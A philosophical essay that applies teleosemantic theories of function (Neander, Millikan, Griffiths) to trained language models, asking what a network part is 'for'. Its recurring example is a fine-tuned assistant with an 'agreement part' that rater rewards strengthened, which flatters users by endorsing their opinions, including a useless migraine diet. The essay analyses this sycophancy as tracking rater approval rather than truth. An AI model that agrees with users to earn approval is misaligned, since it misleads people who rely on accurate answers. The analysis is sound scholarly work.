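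Millikan and Papineau objected that a function is a kind of effect, so we cannot learn from facts about functions which causes an inner state is supposed to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander replied that responding to something is itself a thing that systems do. Selection can therefore favour a visual system for responding to red.

She points out that selection can't favour a sensitivity no ancestor had. Frogs' eyes never reacted to nutritional value, so the frog's inner state is about small, dark, moving things. The nutrition in those things only explains why reacting to them was useful.

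Neander's later work discusses the toad, whose brain researchers have studied in detail. Egan summarises the findings in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. Toads turn towards worm-like things, meaning things of constant width and varying length that move in the direction of their length. Three kinds of cell carry signals about movement from the eye towards the midbrain, but their responses don't match what the toad turns towards, so the brain must process the signals further. The match appears in the optic tectum, a region containing several maps of the toad's field of view. Cells there called T5-2 cells respond selectively to the worm-like pattern, and their activity directly makes the toad turn to the right place.

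Neander concluded that this activity represents a worm-like moving thing at a particular location. She rejected "prey" and "toad food" as descriptions of what it represents, because the cells do not respond to food that does not look like a moving worm. On this account, a toad that turns towards a strip of card moving lengthwise makes no perceptual mistake. But a state that is for responding to small things still misrepresents if something large and looming sets it off. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

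The toad's T5-2 cells also respond to the pattern on the retina, and selection favoured that response too. Neander added a means-end clause to explain why the state is nevertheless about the worm-like thing in the world. On her account, selection favoured responding to the retinal pattern because this was a means of responding to the worm-like thing, and not the other way round.

This uses the same word, "by", to reach the opposite end of the chain. With the heart, the "by" test picks out the nearest effect, but with the toad, the means-end clause passes over the nearest cause. A strict "by" test of what a system responds to seems to pick out the retinal pattern, because responding to the light is the means. Fagerberg and Garson's arguments are about effects and do not settle how far out the cause in a response function should lie.

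The means-end clause can also assign content that is too distal. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Peter Schulte. In it, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads snap only at the red ones because toads need potassium. Potassium does cause the toad's inner state, by way of the colour. The toad responds to potassium by responding to red, so the clause implies that the state is about potassium. But Neander held that perceptual states represent visible features.

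Schulte's own proposal starts from the fact that very different signals can produce the same perception. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. If very different retinal patterns produce the same inner state, the state is not about any one of them. To rule out that it is about a long list of patterns joined by "or", Schulte requires the state to be about the cause that needs the fewest alternatives to describe. When two causes are equally simple, as red and potassium are, he chooses the more immediate, which is red.

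Garson finds the simplicity requirement ad hoc and prefers an older answer from Dretske, that an animal has a state about a thing if it can keep learning new signs of that thing. He also thinks the red insect is a case of a different problem, vertical indeterminacy, because being red and being rich in potassium are properties of the same insect.

Egan accepts Neander's account of what the toad's state is about and thinks it should end the argument among philosophers who base such accounts on function. But she thinks selection plays no part in explaining how toads recognise prey. To explain that, researchers have to find the right cells and establish exactly what activates them, which are facts about toads today. Nobody can say what selection favoured the cells for until this has been done. She regards even talk of representation as just a convenient way to describe what the cells respond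 to.

She also has another way to distinguish correct from incorrect results. An adding device makes a mistake if it combines the states standing for 57 and 43 and ends up in the state standing for 99. This is a mistake because the device computes addition, and we can see that without knowing its history.

Egan is right about the order of discovery, since no one learned about T5-2 cells by studying the ancestors of toads. Her replacement for history is less convincing. A device that gives 99 for 57 and 43 computes some other mathematical function perfectly, so we need a reason to say that it is failing to add. Similarly, a damaged frog's detector responds to the frog's own limbs, so we need a reason to treat the healthy frog as the standard. Past selection could provide that reason, and so could what most frogs do. Her criticism shows that an explanation of how a system works can leave out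 history, but a claim that the system is malfunctioning still needs a standard.

### From single weights to whole networks

Neander, Fagerberg and Garson developed these arguments for organisms and machines. The discussion below extends their reasoning to trained networks, on the assumption that training can confer functions.

All the weights that training adjusts help lower the loss, just as the heart, liver and lungs all help keep an animal alive. Lowering the loss therefore does not distinguish one part from another, so by Fagerberg and Garson's argument it is not the function of any part. By Neander's rule, a part that stops helping to lower the loss is not faulty for that reason alone.

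Lowering the loss also depends on things outside the network, which by itself only takes in text and gives probabilities for the next token. Suppose a model reading the opening of *Anna Karenina* gives "way" a probability of 0.25 and "fashion" 0.05. The loss is 1.39 if the passage continues with "way" and 3.00 if the translator wrote "fashion", though the network does exactly the same thing in both cases. To get a loss, someone has to supply the actual next word and a program has to compare it with the network's output. When a customer uses a finished chatbot, there is usually no loss, because nobody has the correct continuation.

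Describing the function only as giving probabilities is too thin. An untrained network does that too, because its last step converts whatever numbers it receives into probabilities. A network with only that function could hardly malfunction without crashing. But training strengthened a particular response, which was to give high probabilities to the kinds of token that followed that kind of passage in the training text. Next-token prediction can fail if it is understood as this response function. A network that gives "way" almost no probability because its weights are damaged is malfunctioning, but one that gives a low probability to the next word of an unusual sentence is not.

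The agreement part does something more specific than the whole network. It detects an opinion stated in the prompt and favours words that agree with it. Whether this pleases a rater also depends on the rest of the network writing a readable answer and on the rater liking agreement. Fagerberg and Garson discuss a similar case, the nerve cell that makes a muscle contract by releasing the chemical acetylcholine. Physiologists say that the cell is for contracting the muscle. Fagerberg and Garson treat this as shorthand for saying that the cell is for releasing acetylcholine, which is useful because it makes the muscle contract. Similarly, "the part is for pleasing raters" would be shorthand for saying that it is for favouring agreement, which training strengthened because it pleased raters.

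On this view, the part's function is to track a proxy rather than accuracy, so it was working properly when it endorsed the migraine diet.

The same reasoning assigns something different to each level of the system, much as Fagerberg and Garson move from an organism to its circulatory system, from there to the heart, and from the heart to its valves:

| Item | What it does itself | What it does only with help |
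|---|---|---|
| One weight | Multiplies a signal by a number | Helps to detect an opinion |
| Agreement part | Responds to a stated opinion by favouring agreement | Helps to write an answer that pleases a rater |
| Whole network | Gives probabilities for the next token | Lowers the loss, given the actual next token and a program that computes the loss |

The first row suggests an objection. The agreement part seems to favour agreement by multiplying and adding numbers. If a part's function is its most proximal activity, then this part would be for arithmetic, and so would every other part of the network. The view would then fail to distinguish parts by their function, which is the same objection its proponents raise against distal functions.

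Fagerberg and Garson address the same objection about the heart, whose chambers contract and whose valves open and shut. They answer that the heart pumps because its components perform their activities, not by performing some other activity itself. The word "by" links two activities of the same thing, but the contracting and opening are activities of the heart's components. Similarly, the multiplications are activities of the individual weights, and the agreement part detects opinions because its weights multiply. So the "by" test doesn't lead from the part down to its arithmetic.

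This answer does not guarantee that favouring agreement is the part's own activity. In most language models, each part adds numbers to a running total that later parts use and that the last step turns into probabilities. If the agreement part's numbers directly raise the probability of agreeing words, the part favours agreement by itself. But if they only make a difference because a later part uses them and favours agreement, the agreement part is like the nerve cell. Its own function would be to signal that the prompt contains an opinion, and favouring agreement would be the function of the two parts together.

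The cause needs similar care, because what directly activates the part is a pattern of numbers from earlier parts of the network. Under Neander's means-end clause, we can say that the part responds to the prompt by responding to those numbers. But the clause may also let us say that the part responds to the user's opinion, since the opinion causes the words that express it, much as potassium causes the insect's redness. Schulte's rules would pick out the statement of the opinion instead. Suppose the part responds to "I'm sure that", "everyone knows" and many other phrases. "A stated opinion" is then a simpler description of the cause than a list of phrases, and the statement is a more immediate cause than the opinion behind it. By his rules, the part is for detecting stated opinions, so it makes no mistake when someone argues for a view that they don't hold. His rules are for perception,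 though, and it is unclear whether a prompt is enough like a retinal image for them to apply.

The most serious difficulty for the proximal view is that we can use it to identify a part's function only after something else has settled where the part begins and ends. The heart has a visible boundary, and biologists had identified it as an organ long before anyone argued about its function. A researcher studying a network, however, can treat a single unit, a group of units or a whole pathway as the part. If the part includes only the detector, its proximal function is to signal an opinion, but if it also includes whatever acts on that signal, its function is to favour agreement. Training does not obviously single out either boundary, because gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight.

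## The view that the function is the training objective

To use the proximal view, we have to know where a part begins and ends. We avoid that problem if we define a part's function by the training objective, the quantity used to score the model during training. The objective is a short piece of a computer program, and the developers who wrote it can in principle recalculate every correction to every weight. Biologists studying the frog, by contrast, can only infer what its ancestors ate.

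The main argument for this view is that everything else, including the raters' liking for agreement, the designers' wish for accuracy and the facts about migraine, affected the weights only by changing the loss. That would support Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss.

Natural selection likewise acts on an organism's parts through fitness, but biologists don't say that the liver is for fitness. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, explains why. He divides an animal's overall capacity to survive and reproduce into simpler capacities, such as feeding and escaping predators, and divides feeding further into chewing food, breaking it down and absorbing it. A part's function is what it contributed to the overall capacity, so the overall capacity is not the function of any part.

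Griffiths treats tools similarly. Corkscrews continue to exist because people keep making them, but we say that a corkscrew is for removing corks because that is why people keep making them. He calls the capacity to remove corks a "penultimate level capacity", one step below the capacity to be reproduced. He suggests that a wolf is for being an effective predator in temperate climates.

On this account, lowering the loss corresponds to fitness, and predicting the next token corresponds to removing corks. Prediction is then a reasonable function for a whole pretrained network, while its parts have narrower functions. Giving the parts narrower functions also answers Fagerberg and Garson's objection that a function shared by every part doesn't distinguish them. Goldstein and Levinstein's phrase "role in minimizing the loss" fits this reading if a part's role is its particular contribution.

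### What success would be

A network's loss is low because it predicts well, but "predicts well" and "lowers the loss" differ as descriptions of a model in use. Lowering the loss means changing the weights, so a finished network doesn't do it. A chatbot's answer to a customer usually has no loss, so if the function is to lower the loss, the answer is neither a success nor a failure.

It is also odd to call the model's output a prediction when the model is generating text. A program picks a token that the model gave a fairly high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The next token is whatever the program picked, so there is no independent fact for the prediction to match.

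The response function described earlier, which is to match how similar passages continued in the training text, gives a standard even when the model is writing, though not always one that a user would want. Suppose that 80% of the training passages that state the capital of Australia give "Canberra" and 20% give "Sydney", and treat each name as one token. These are the average losses for two networks:

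| Probability for "Canberra" | Probability for "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The first network predicts the text better, but if the program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it will tell about one user in five that Australia's capital is Sydney. The second network almost always gives the right answer.

When a model is fine-tuned on ratings, an answer succeeds if it would earn a high score, and the objective is no longer to predict anything. The assistant that endorsed the migraine diet therefore succeeded by its fine-tuning objective if the reward model scores agreement highly, and by its pretraining objective if text of that kind usually endorses the diet.

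### "Just next-token predictors"

Many people use the pretraining objective to say what a language model really is. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2024 that next-token prediction is what such a model does and called this "an engineering fact". He added that, notably, prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before. His claim leaves open how much models can achieve by predicting tokens.

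According to Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Bender and Koller, Landgrebe and Smith, and Hicks and colleagues argue that models cannot understand language because their function is to fill in missing words. This may not be the best account of Bender and Koller. In the passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote, Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on the form of language cannot connect its utterances to the world. That argument is about the training data, so it would apply equally to a model that had a different function but learned only from text.

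Even if a model's function is to predict the next token, it may still understand language, because a function doesn't limit the means of performing it. Søgaard's example is the line "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou", whose next word is "viewest". A model could get this right by memorising Shakespeare, but most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. They have to guess the rest, and Søgaard thinks such guessing requires a grasp of meaning. The limit on memory shows that a model needs some general method, but not that the method always has to involve meaning, since grammar and common word patterns also help with guessing.

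Goldstein and Levinstein give more direct evidence for one small model. Researchers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then used a separate program to classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's inner activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models playing such games "don't merely predict the next word". This is compatible with their claim about function, because tracking the board is a way of predicting moves, so part of the network can be for tracking the board while the whole network is for prediction.

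### Number crunching, Play-Doh and WD-40

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) begin by imagining two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone does not explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and poor on whisking eggs. This counts against the claim that LLMs are just next-token predictors. But if a network's function is to predict the kind of text it was trained on, the two systems have different functions, and we should expect their abilities to differ.

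They also worry about the consequences of accepting the slogan, because they find it hard to see how a mere predictor could threaten humanity or be to blame for biased answers. Blame may depend on what a thing is for, but danger does not, since a dam that is only for holding back water can still flood a valley if it bursts.

Their first main argument is that whatever justifies describing a language model as predicting tokens, and not just crunching numbers, also justifies describing most chatbots as producing answers, and not just predicting tokens. Almost nobody says that a language model only crunches numbers. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is because training rewarded and punished the model's predictions, and the arithmetic was the means of making them. Most chatbots then go through further training, which rewards answers that satisfy a user or have an agreeable tone.

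Grzankowski and colleagues support this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it as a toy, so it became one. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but they find little evidence that the company has changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better. They conclude that it is still a water displacer. A fine-tuned chatbot is like Play-Doh because its makers went on to optimise it for something new.

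The stopping-point argument succeeds against the claim that a fine-tuned chatbot is only a next-token predictor because that is what training rewarded. But the argument itself reads functions off the training objective, adding only that there was more than one objective, so it doesn't count against that method. It also gives no reason to assign any function beyond prediction to a model that has only been pretrained. By the WD-40 standard, such a model is still a predictor even if people use it all day to answer questions.

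The WD-40 verdict is doubtful on a selected-effects theory. Griffiths says that a product's counterpart to fitness is its tendency to be reproduced. If the company keeps making the old formula partly because customers buy it for squeaky hinges, lubrication helps explain why WD-40 is on the shelves, and so it is one of the product's functions. Redesigning a product is good evidence that it has a new function, but people can also keep an unchanged product for a new reason. Whether the same holds for a model that people keep and copy because it is useful depends on whether deployment can confer functions.

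### The gene's-eye view

In their other main argument, Grzankowski and colleagues compare the slogan to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams put forward and Richard Dawkins made famous. On this view, only genes are units of selection, and organisms are what genes build. They say that the view has lost ground because it leaves too much out. For example, some genes spread by copying themselves at the expense of the rest of the genome, and describing that conflict requires recognising selection at both levels. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which deal with the world and so determine which replicators succeed.

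Grzankowski and colleagues compare predicting tokens, which is how a model assembles sentences, to copying genes, which is part of how life builds organisms. In both cases, describing the assembly leaves out the structure of the result. A model that used only the previous token would write badly. Real models use many earlier tokens and the relations between them, through components called attention heads, and in doing so they have learned a network of associations that includes grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that models are both next-token predictors and "token network mapping devices".

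Proponents of this view say that simple reinforcement learning and natural selection do not merely resemble each other but have the same form. Suppose a model chooses between agreeing and disagreeing, each with a weight of 1, so the chances are even. Each time it agrees, it earns a reward that adds 1 to the weight for agreeing, while disagreeing earns nothing. After it agrees three times, the weights are 4 and 1, and the chance of agreeing is 80%. In a population, the corresponding result would be 80 animals in 100 having the successful behaviour.

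Like the comparison with the crying infant, this analogy fits fine-tuning better than pretraining. Pretraining raises the probability of the actual next token, whichever token the model favoured. It also scores each token separately, so nothing in it corresponds to selection among whole sentences. In fine-tuning, the reward model scores whole answers, which can succeed or fail as units, much like Hull's interactors. The analogy therefore supports a higher-level function mainly for fine-tuned models.

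The argument shows less about pretraining. An explanation of how a model writes a coherent paragraph has to describe the associations it has learned, which "it predicts the next token" does not do. But those associations lasted because they improved the model's predictions. They can explain how the network performs its function without being another function of the whole network, just as the workings of a heart's valves explain how it pumps.

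### Which phase of training counts

When there are several training objectives, the view needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose that raters always prefer "Canberra", so fine-tuning raises its probability from 0.80 to 0.99. The average loss on the original text then rises from 0.50 to 0.93. Fine-tuning has made the network worse by the pretraining objective and better by the fine-tuning objective.

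Theories that rely on recent selection favour the later phase. Godfrey-Smith supported them in 1994 with cases of traits that probably began by doing something else. For example, bones may first have stored phosphates and only later supported the body. His definition therefore requires success under selection *in the recent past* (quoted in Schwartz 1999, *Proper Function and Recent Selection*).

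A part can have a function because of a later training phase even if it did not grow in that phase. Griffiths describes animals that retreat from serious fights and so avoid injury. They can become less common as aggressive animals spread, but avoiding injury still explains why some of them remain, so it is a function of retreating. Similarly, fine-tuning might halve the strength of a part that favours blunt answers without removing it, because bluntness sometimes scores well. Earning those scores would then explain why the part remains.

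It is less clear what function to assign to parts that fine-tuning left unchanged. Suppose pretraining produced a part that helps the model continue sonnets, and no fine-tuning prompt called for one. The part was never active, so fine-tuning did not change it. It still helps with sonnets as much as before, but fine-tuning did nothing to preserve it.

On Griffiths's test, a trait like this keeps an old function until it has gone so long without contributing in that way that we would expect it to have deteriorated significantly. Animals in dark caves, for example, lose their eyes, but the loss takes many generations and depends on harmful mutations turning up.

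Training can have an equivalent of this wasting, because many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The gradient restores what the shrinking removes from a useful part, while an idle part fades. If each step removes one ten-thousandth of a weight, an idle weight keeps 95% of its strength after 500 steps and 37% after 10,000. By Griffiths's test, the sonnet part would probably keep its function through a short fine-tuning run and lose it in a long one. Without weight decay, an idle part would never fade by itself, so it would keep its old function however long fine-tuning lasted.

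Schwartz objects that theories of this kind depend too heavily on selection that may never have happened. Natural selection needs variation, and a very useful trait may hardly vary, in part because selection favours animals that reliably develop it. Feathers could also persist because of warmth rather than flight, if poorly feathered birds die of cold before they ever try to fly. Biologists rarely know which of these has happened recently, but they are confident that feathers are for flying. Schwartz therefore requires that selection favoured the trait for the effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and that the effect contributed to survival and reproduction recently.

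His proposal suits a part that was already good enough when fine-tuning began. Suppose that a part which makes verbs agree with their subjects helped with every highly scored answer and never needed correcting. It did contribute to the scores, but fine-tuning did not visibly select it. The three theories treat such parts differently:

| What happened to the part in fine-tuning | Godfrey-Smith | Griffiths | Schwartz |
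|---|---|---|---|
| It raised scores, and corrections strengthened or maintained it | It is for what it did to raise scores | The same | The same |
| It raised scores, but nothing altered it | No function, unless "recent" includes pretraining | Keeps its old function | Keeps its old function if that is how it raised scores |
| It was idle | No function, unless "recent" includes pretraining | Keeps its old function until it would have faded | No function, unless "recent" includes pretraining |

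Griffiths's answer about idle parts seems the best. If a user asks for a sonnet after fine-tuning and a part that had been idle helps to write it, it would be strange to say that the part is for nothing. His test also gives a way to decide how far back to look, while Schwartz deliberately leaves "recently" undefined. If the sonnet fails because fine-tuning altered an earlier part that used to send the sonnet part its signal, this would be a mismatch rather than a malfunction of the sonnet part.

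Søgaard argues against philosophers who hold that only chatbots trained on feedback can refer to things in the world. He describes an extreme case in which fine-tuning changes no weights because the model was already good at dialogue. The fine-tuned chatbot is then identical to the original, and he thinks it absurd that one could understand language when the other does not. Selected-effects theorists could resist the same objection about functions, because they already accept that identical things can have different functions if their histories differ. They would still have to decide whether a phase that changed nothing is part of the history of selection, as with the verb part.

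Neander and Rosenberg proposed another way to use the history in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (2012). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they trace a trait's line of descent and divide it into segments wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. The effect is a function of the trait only if there was selection for it in the trait's own segment. For a network, the line would be the same part at successive steps of training.

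Where we divide a model's training into periods of selection depends on which effect we ask about. Selection for predicting the next token stops when pretraining ends, unless the developers mix ordinary text into the later phase. Selection for making verbs agree with their subjects can continue through both phases, since raters also dislike bad grammar. So if the part of the model that handles agreement is for making verbs agree, its function stays the same throughout. If it is for whatever training scores, its function changes when the developers change the scoring, even though the part keeps doing the same thing.

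## The view that the function is tracking what made outputs succeed

An output usually succeeds in training because of something outside the network. The answers that agreed with raters scored well because the raters held the opinions they had typed, or perhaps because those opinions were true. Ruth Millikan's theory is about such conditions. Applied to a trained model, it implies that a part's function is to track whatever condition had to hold for its signal to help.

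### Food for the frog

In theories that explain representation by function, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neander focuses on the systems that produce the state, which in the frog are the eyes and the part of the brain that processes their signals. Millikan focuses on the systems that use the state, which she calls its consumers. In the frog, these are the mechanisms that aim the tongue, swallow and digest.

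Millikan then asks what had to be true when the detector fired for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why selection kept it. Snapping helped ancestral frogs survive only when they snapped at food, so the signal represents food, and the detector's function is to fire when food is in front of the frog. A pellet therefore produces a false signal even if the frog's eyes are working perfectly. Neander rejects this answer because no frog ever sensed nutrition, but Millikan needs only that food was there on the occasions that explain why frogs still have the detector.

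Naming the consumer does not by itself settle what the signal is about, because the consumer also has a chain of effects. The tongue mechanism hits a small moving thing, brings it to the mouth and so feeds the frog. If its job is only to hit small moving things, it does that job when it hits a pellet, and Neander's answer follows again. If we choose the stomach as the consumer, the signal seems to be about digestible things.

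This view relies on Millikan's notion of a Normal condition (the capital is hers), a condition that helps explain how a mechanism did its job on the past occasions for which selection kept it. Normal conditions need not be common. Most sperm never meet an egg, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for fertilisation. Likewise, a frog's detector could have the function of detecting food even if most of its alarms were false, provided that the few true ones helped frogs more than the false ones hurt them.

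A frog's snap feeds it only when many conditions hold, including gravity and the absence of predators, but the detector is not for tracking gravity or predators. Millikan narrows the list by requiring a mapping between the signal and the condition. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains this with Millikan's example of the honeybee's dance, whose properties vary with the location of the nectar. That correspondence lets the watching bees do their job. The frog's signal similarly varies with when and where food appears, but no feature of it varies with gravity.

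The same meal can still be described as a fly, food or a source of protein. Martínez argues that Millikan's theory does not choose between these descriptions, and looks for whatever keeps the useful properties together. In his example, the properties of being orange, round and nourishing occur together because of the biology of peaches, so the creature's state is about peaches. In Artiga's explanation-based teleosemantics, the condition that best explains why selection favoured the mechanism determines what the state is about. Both proposals keep Millikan's general approach and try to make its answer more precise.

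A more worrying objection is that Normal conditions can be too remote from anything the animal can detect. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, some of which acquire a mechanism that responds to red. These kimus like red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mechanism spreads because it saves kimus from snorfs. Millikan's method then seems to imply that the kimu's inner state represents the absence of snorfs, even if no kimu could recognise a snorf. The same doubt arises for a network part that supposedly tracks something about raters, when the network has only ever received text.

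### Who uses the signal in a language model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement part was active during fine-tuning on 100 prompts that each stated an opinion, and the assistant agreed every time. In 85 cases the rater held the opinion and marked the answer up. In the other 15 the rater was testing the assistant with a claim they knew to be false, and marked the answer down. Of the 85 sincere opinions, 60 were true and 25 were false, but the raters did not notice the errors.

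| Condition | Cases among the 85 successes | Cases among the 15 failures |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states an opinion | 85 | 15 |
| The rater holds that opinion | 85 | 0 |
| The opinion is true | 60 | 0 |

A stated opinion corresponds to the small, dark, moving thing in the frog example, because it was present whether or not the response succeeded. An opinion that the rater holds corresponds to food, because it was present in every success and in no failure. Truth was missing from 25 successes, so agreement could score well without it.

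If the raters had looked up every claim, the 25 false opinions would have counted as failures too. Truth would then have been present in all 60 successes and none of the 40 failures, and the part would have been for tracking true opinions. The part itself could be much the same in both histories. Counts like these are only a guide, because Normal conditions have to explain the successes, and two conditions can occur together throughout training when only one of them explains the successes.

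Rater approval would separate the successes from the failures perfectly only because approval is what counts as success in this example. Saying that the part tracks approval is as uninformative as saying that the frog's detector tracks whatever improves fitness. An informative description has to name what the approval depended on, which here is whether the rater held the opinion.

These numbers take the consumer's job to be earning a high score. Several things could be the consumer, though, and they have different jobs:

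| Consumer | Its job | What the agreement part tracks | Was its signal right in the migraine case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers of the network | To favour agreeing words when there is something to agree with | Stated opinions | Yes |
| The output step, together with the scoring | To produce an answer that the rater marks up | Opinions that the rater will approve of hearing confirmed | Yes, if the user believes in the diet |
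| The human reader | To form true beliefs and act on them | Correct opinions | No |

The later layers are the most literal consumers, because they receive the part's numbers and were trained along with it. Their job could also be described more broadly, as helping to earn a high score, and then the condition in the middle row would apply to them too. So choosing a consumer narrows the options but doesn't settle how much of the chain belongs to the consumer's job.

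The output step is a poor consumer by itself because it treats the numbers from every part the same way. It depends on an opinion being present only if we count the scoring that followed.

The reader uses the finished answer and never receives the part's signal. Readers need correct answers, since a useless diet doesn't help someone with migraine. But this need is relevant to the part's function only if it helps explain why training strengthened the part. When a rater scores an answer without trying the diet, the diet's effects don't influence the network's training. If raters had tried the diets for a month before scoring, the reader's need for truth would have shaped the part as the frog's need for food shaped its detector.

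### Two arguments that training selects for information about the world

So far, the best candidate for what is tracked is the stated opinion on one reading and the rater's own opinion on another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more optimistic about truth. They ask whether a language model's vectors (lists of numbers) can be about things such as dogs and uranium when the model has learned only from text. The published version (2026) sets two conditions. An inner state must have the right causal and informational relations to the thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

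They think text can meet the informational condition because people who deal with the world wrote it. Most people who think about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their thoughts are still about uranium because a chain of testimony connects them to it. A model is another link in such a chain.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues mainly from preference fine-tuning that models meet the selection condition. The raters who rank a model's answers usually follow written norms, which often include truthfulness. Truthfulness depends on how the world is, so training that rewards truthful answers gives the model the function of producing them. A summary by the same writers on a philosophy blog, under the same title, applies this to inner states, arguing that those which help the model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry matters to success.

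The argument works where the ratings depended on whether answers were true. But raters who are told to reward truth can reward only what looks true to them. In the made-up history above, such raters gave high marks to 25 false answers. Another part of the same assistant might store facts about medicines and raise scores whenever raters checked the facts, and that part could well be for tracking medical truth. So the argument can succeed for one part of a model and fail for another, and we can't tell which from the raters' instructions.

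Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to make such a difference. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) already produced impressive text after pretraining alone, and it would be odd if a relatively small extra procedure decided whether their states are about anything. This is a weak objection to the claim about functions, because brief selection can give a part a new function without altering it much, just as people may keep making an old product because it has found a new use. The objection has force for the many inner states that fine-tuning did not affect, because the argument from ratings does not apply to them.

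The other argument, which Coelho Mollo and Millière offer more tentatively, concerns pretraining in limited domains such as games. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. If a model sees enough lists of game moves, the most efficient way to predict the next move may be to learn the rules and keep track of the board. Tracking the board would then be one of the things training selected for. Their main evidence is the Othello model's internal record of the board.

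One objection is that a computer could generate the same lists of legal moves without any physical Othello board, and the network would develop the same states. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a game has a small world of its own, with pieces, positions and rules that are not rules of language. This seems right, since people who play chess blindfold also share a position without a physical board. It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond games, because the facts about a subject such as migraine do not determine what people write about it in the way that the rules of Othello determine which moves can come next. To predict text about migraine well, a model also has to predict popular mistakes.

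They also review experiments on ordinary language. In one, researchers used the inner states of language models to recover the coordinates and shared borders of cities and countries. They did better than chance, and better still with larger models. In another, researchers showed GPT-3 some colour words paired with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, and it then gave good codes for colour words that were not among the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think such results settle the question, because some correspondence between two sets of things is trivially easy to find. The experiments show that the models contain the information, but the selection condition requires that training kept the states because they carry it.

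Their emphasis on selection implies that a language model's states gain no new function just from being attached to a robot. In SayCan, for example, a language model breaks down an instruction, such as bringing someone an apple, into steps that a robot carries out, but nobody trained the model on whether the robot brought the apple. According to their summary, newer models that learn from images, language and recorded actions together are different, because training keeps some of the models' states for helping to choose actions that work. In that case the world can affect success without the result depending on a rater's opinion.

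### What raters pass on

Florin Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023), which appeared in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, rejects the argument from ratings. It accepts that training is a kind of selection and asks what training selects for. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the world that the detector represents also tests it. Cojocariu argues that a language model is tested for linguistic adequacy instead. Pretraining keeps states that model patterns in text, and ratings keep outputs that people approve of as text. The raters know about the world, but the model receives only a number for each answer, so its link to the world derives from theirs.

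A function can be about the world rather than people's approval even when people's judgement determines what gets selected. Breeders choose which pointing dogs have puppies based on whether they are satisfied with a dog's work. A dog's pointing is still about birds, because the breeders were satisfied when there were birds where the dog pointed. The case would be similar if raters reliably approved of true answers because they were true. The objection is stronger when raters can't tell true answers from convincing ones, and then it gives the same result as the table of successes and failures.

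Cojocariu also argues that a language model's states are less directly connected to the world than a frog's fly detector is. The detector stops firing when the fly is gone, but fires and flies are only remote causes of a model's states, through the people who wrote about them. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. Outside is now a lethal near-vacuum, and the settlers soon change how they use the word "outside", but the model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air.

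The Mars case is weaker evidence than it seems. A frog in a laboratory where every small, dark, moving thing is a pellet also keeps snapping, and we don't conclude that its detector was never for food. The advice about fresh air could equally come from states whose function is to track conditions on Earth, even though they are now operating somewhere else.

But the frog's detector responds to each new fly, while the model has nothing that responds to the air outside. From moment to moment, a part of the model responds to the prompt. This favours saying that the agreement part tracks stated opinions, because removing the opinion from the prompt turns the part off, while a change in the facts about migraine doesn't affect it. It does not rule out states whose function is to store lasting facts, since a fact that doesn't change gives a state nothing to respond to.

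### Words and the company they keep

Fintan Mallory, who gave the Umeå University talk on word embeddings, also starts from consumers. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Grindrod explains that the Word2vec program produces embeddings by training a small network to predict missing words from the words around them. Mallory argues that an embedding describes facts about language, specifically about the contexts in which the word appears.

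To apply Millikan's method, suppose that the embedding for "frog" leads the network to give "pond" a high probability. The prediction succeeds only if "pond" tends to occur near "frog" in the text. Whether frogs live in ponds matters only through its effect on what people write. If every text in the collection described frogs as reptiles, an embedding that led the network to expect "reptile" would be accurate, even though the texts would be wrong.

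Mallory also borrows Millikan's term "pushmi-pullyu" for representations that both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. On this view, an embedding describes a word's surroundings and directs the network's predictions. He further argues that moving from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what they represent. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", a well-known result that Grindrod reports.

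If the assistant's agreement part dates from pretraining, Mallory's approach suggests it tracks the fact that agreement tends to follow a statement of opinion in passages of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models track features of the world without dividing it up as people do, because models' training and conditions of success are so unlike ours. "Stated opinion" may then be only our nearest label for a mixture of confident phrasing, the use of "I" and a few topics that people like to argue about.

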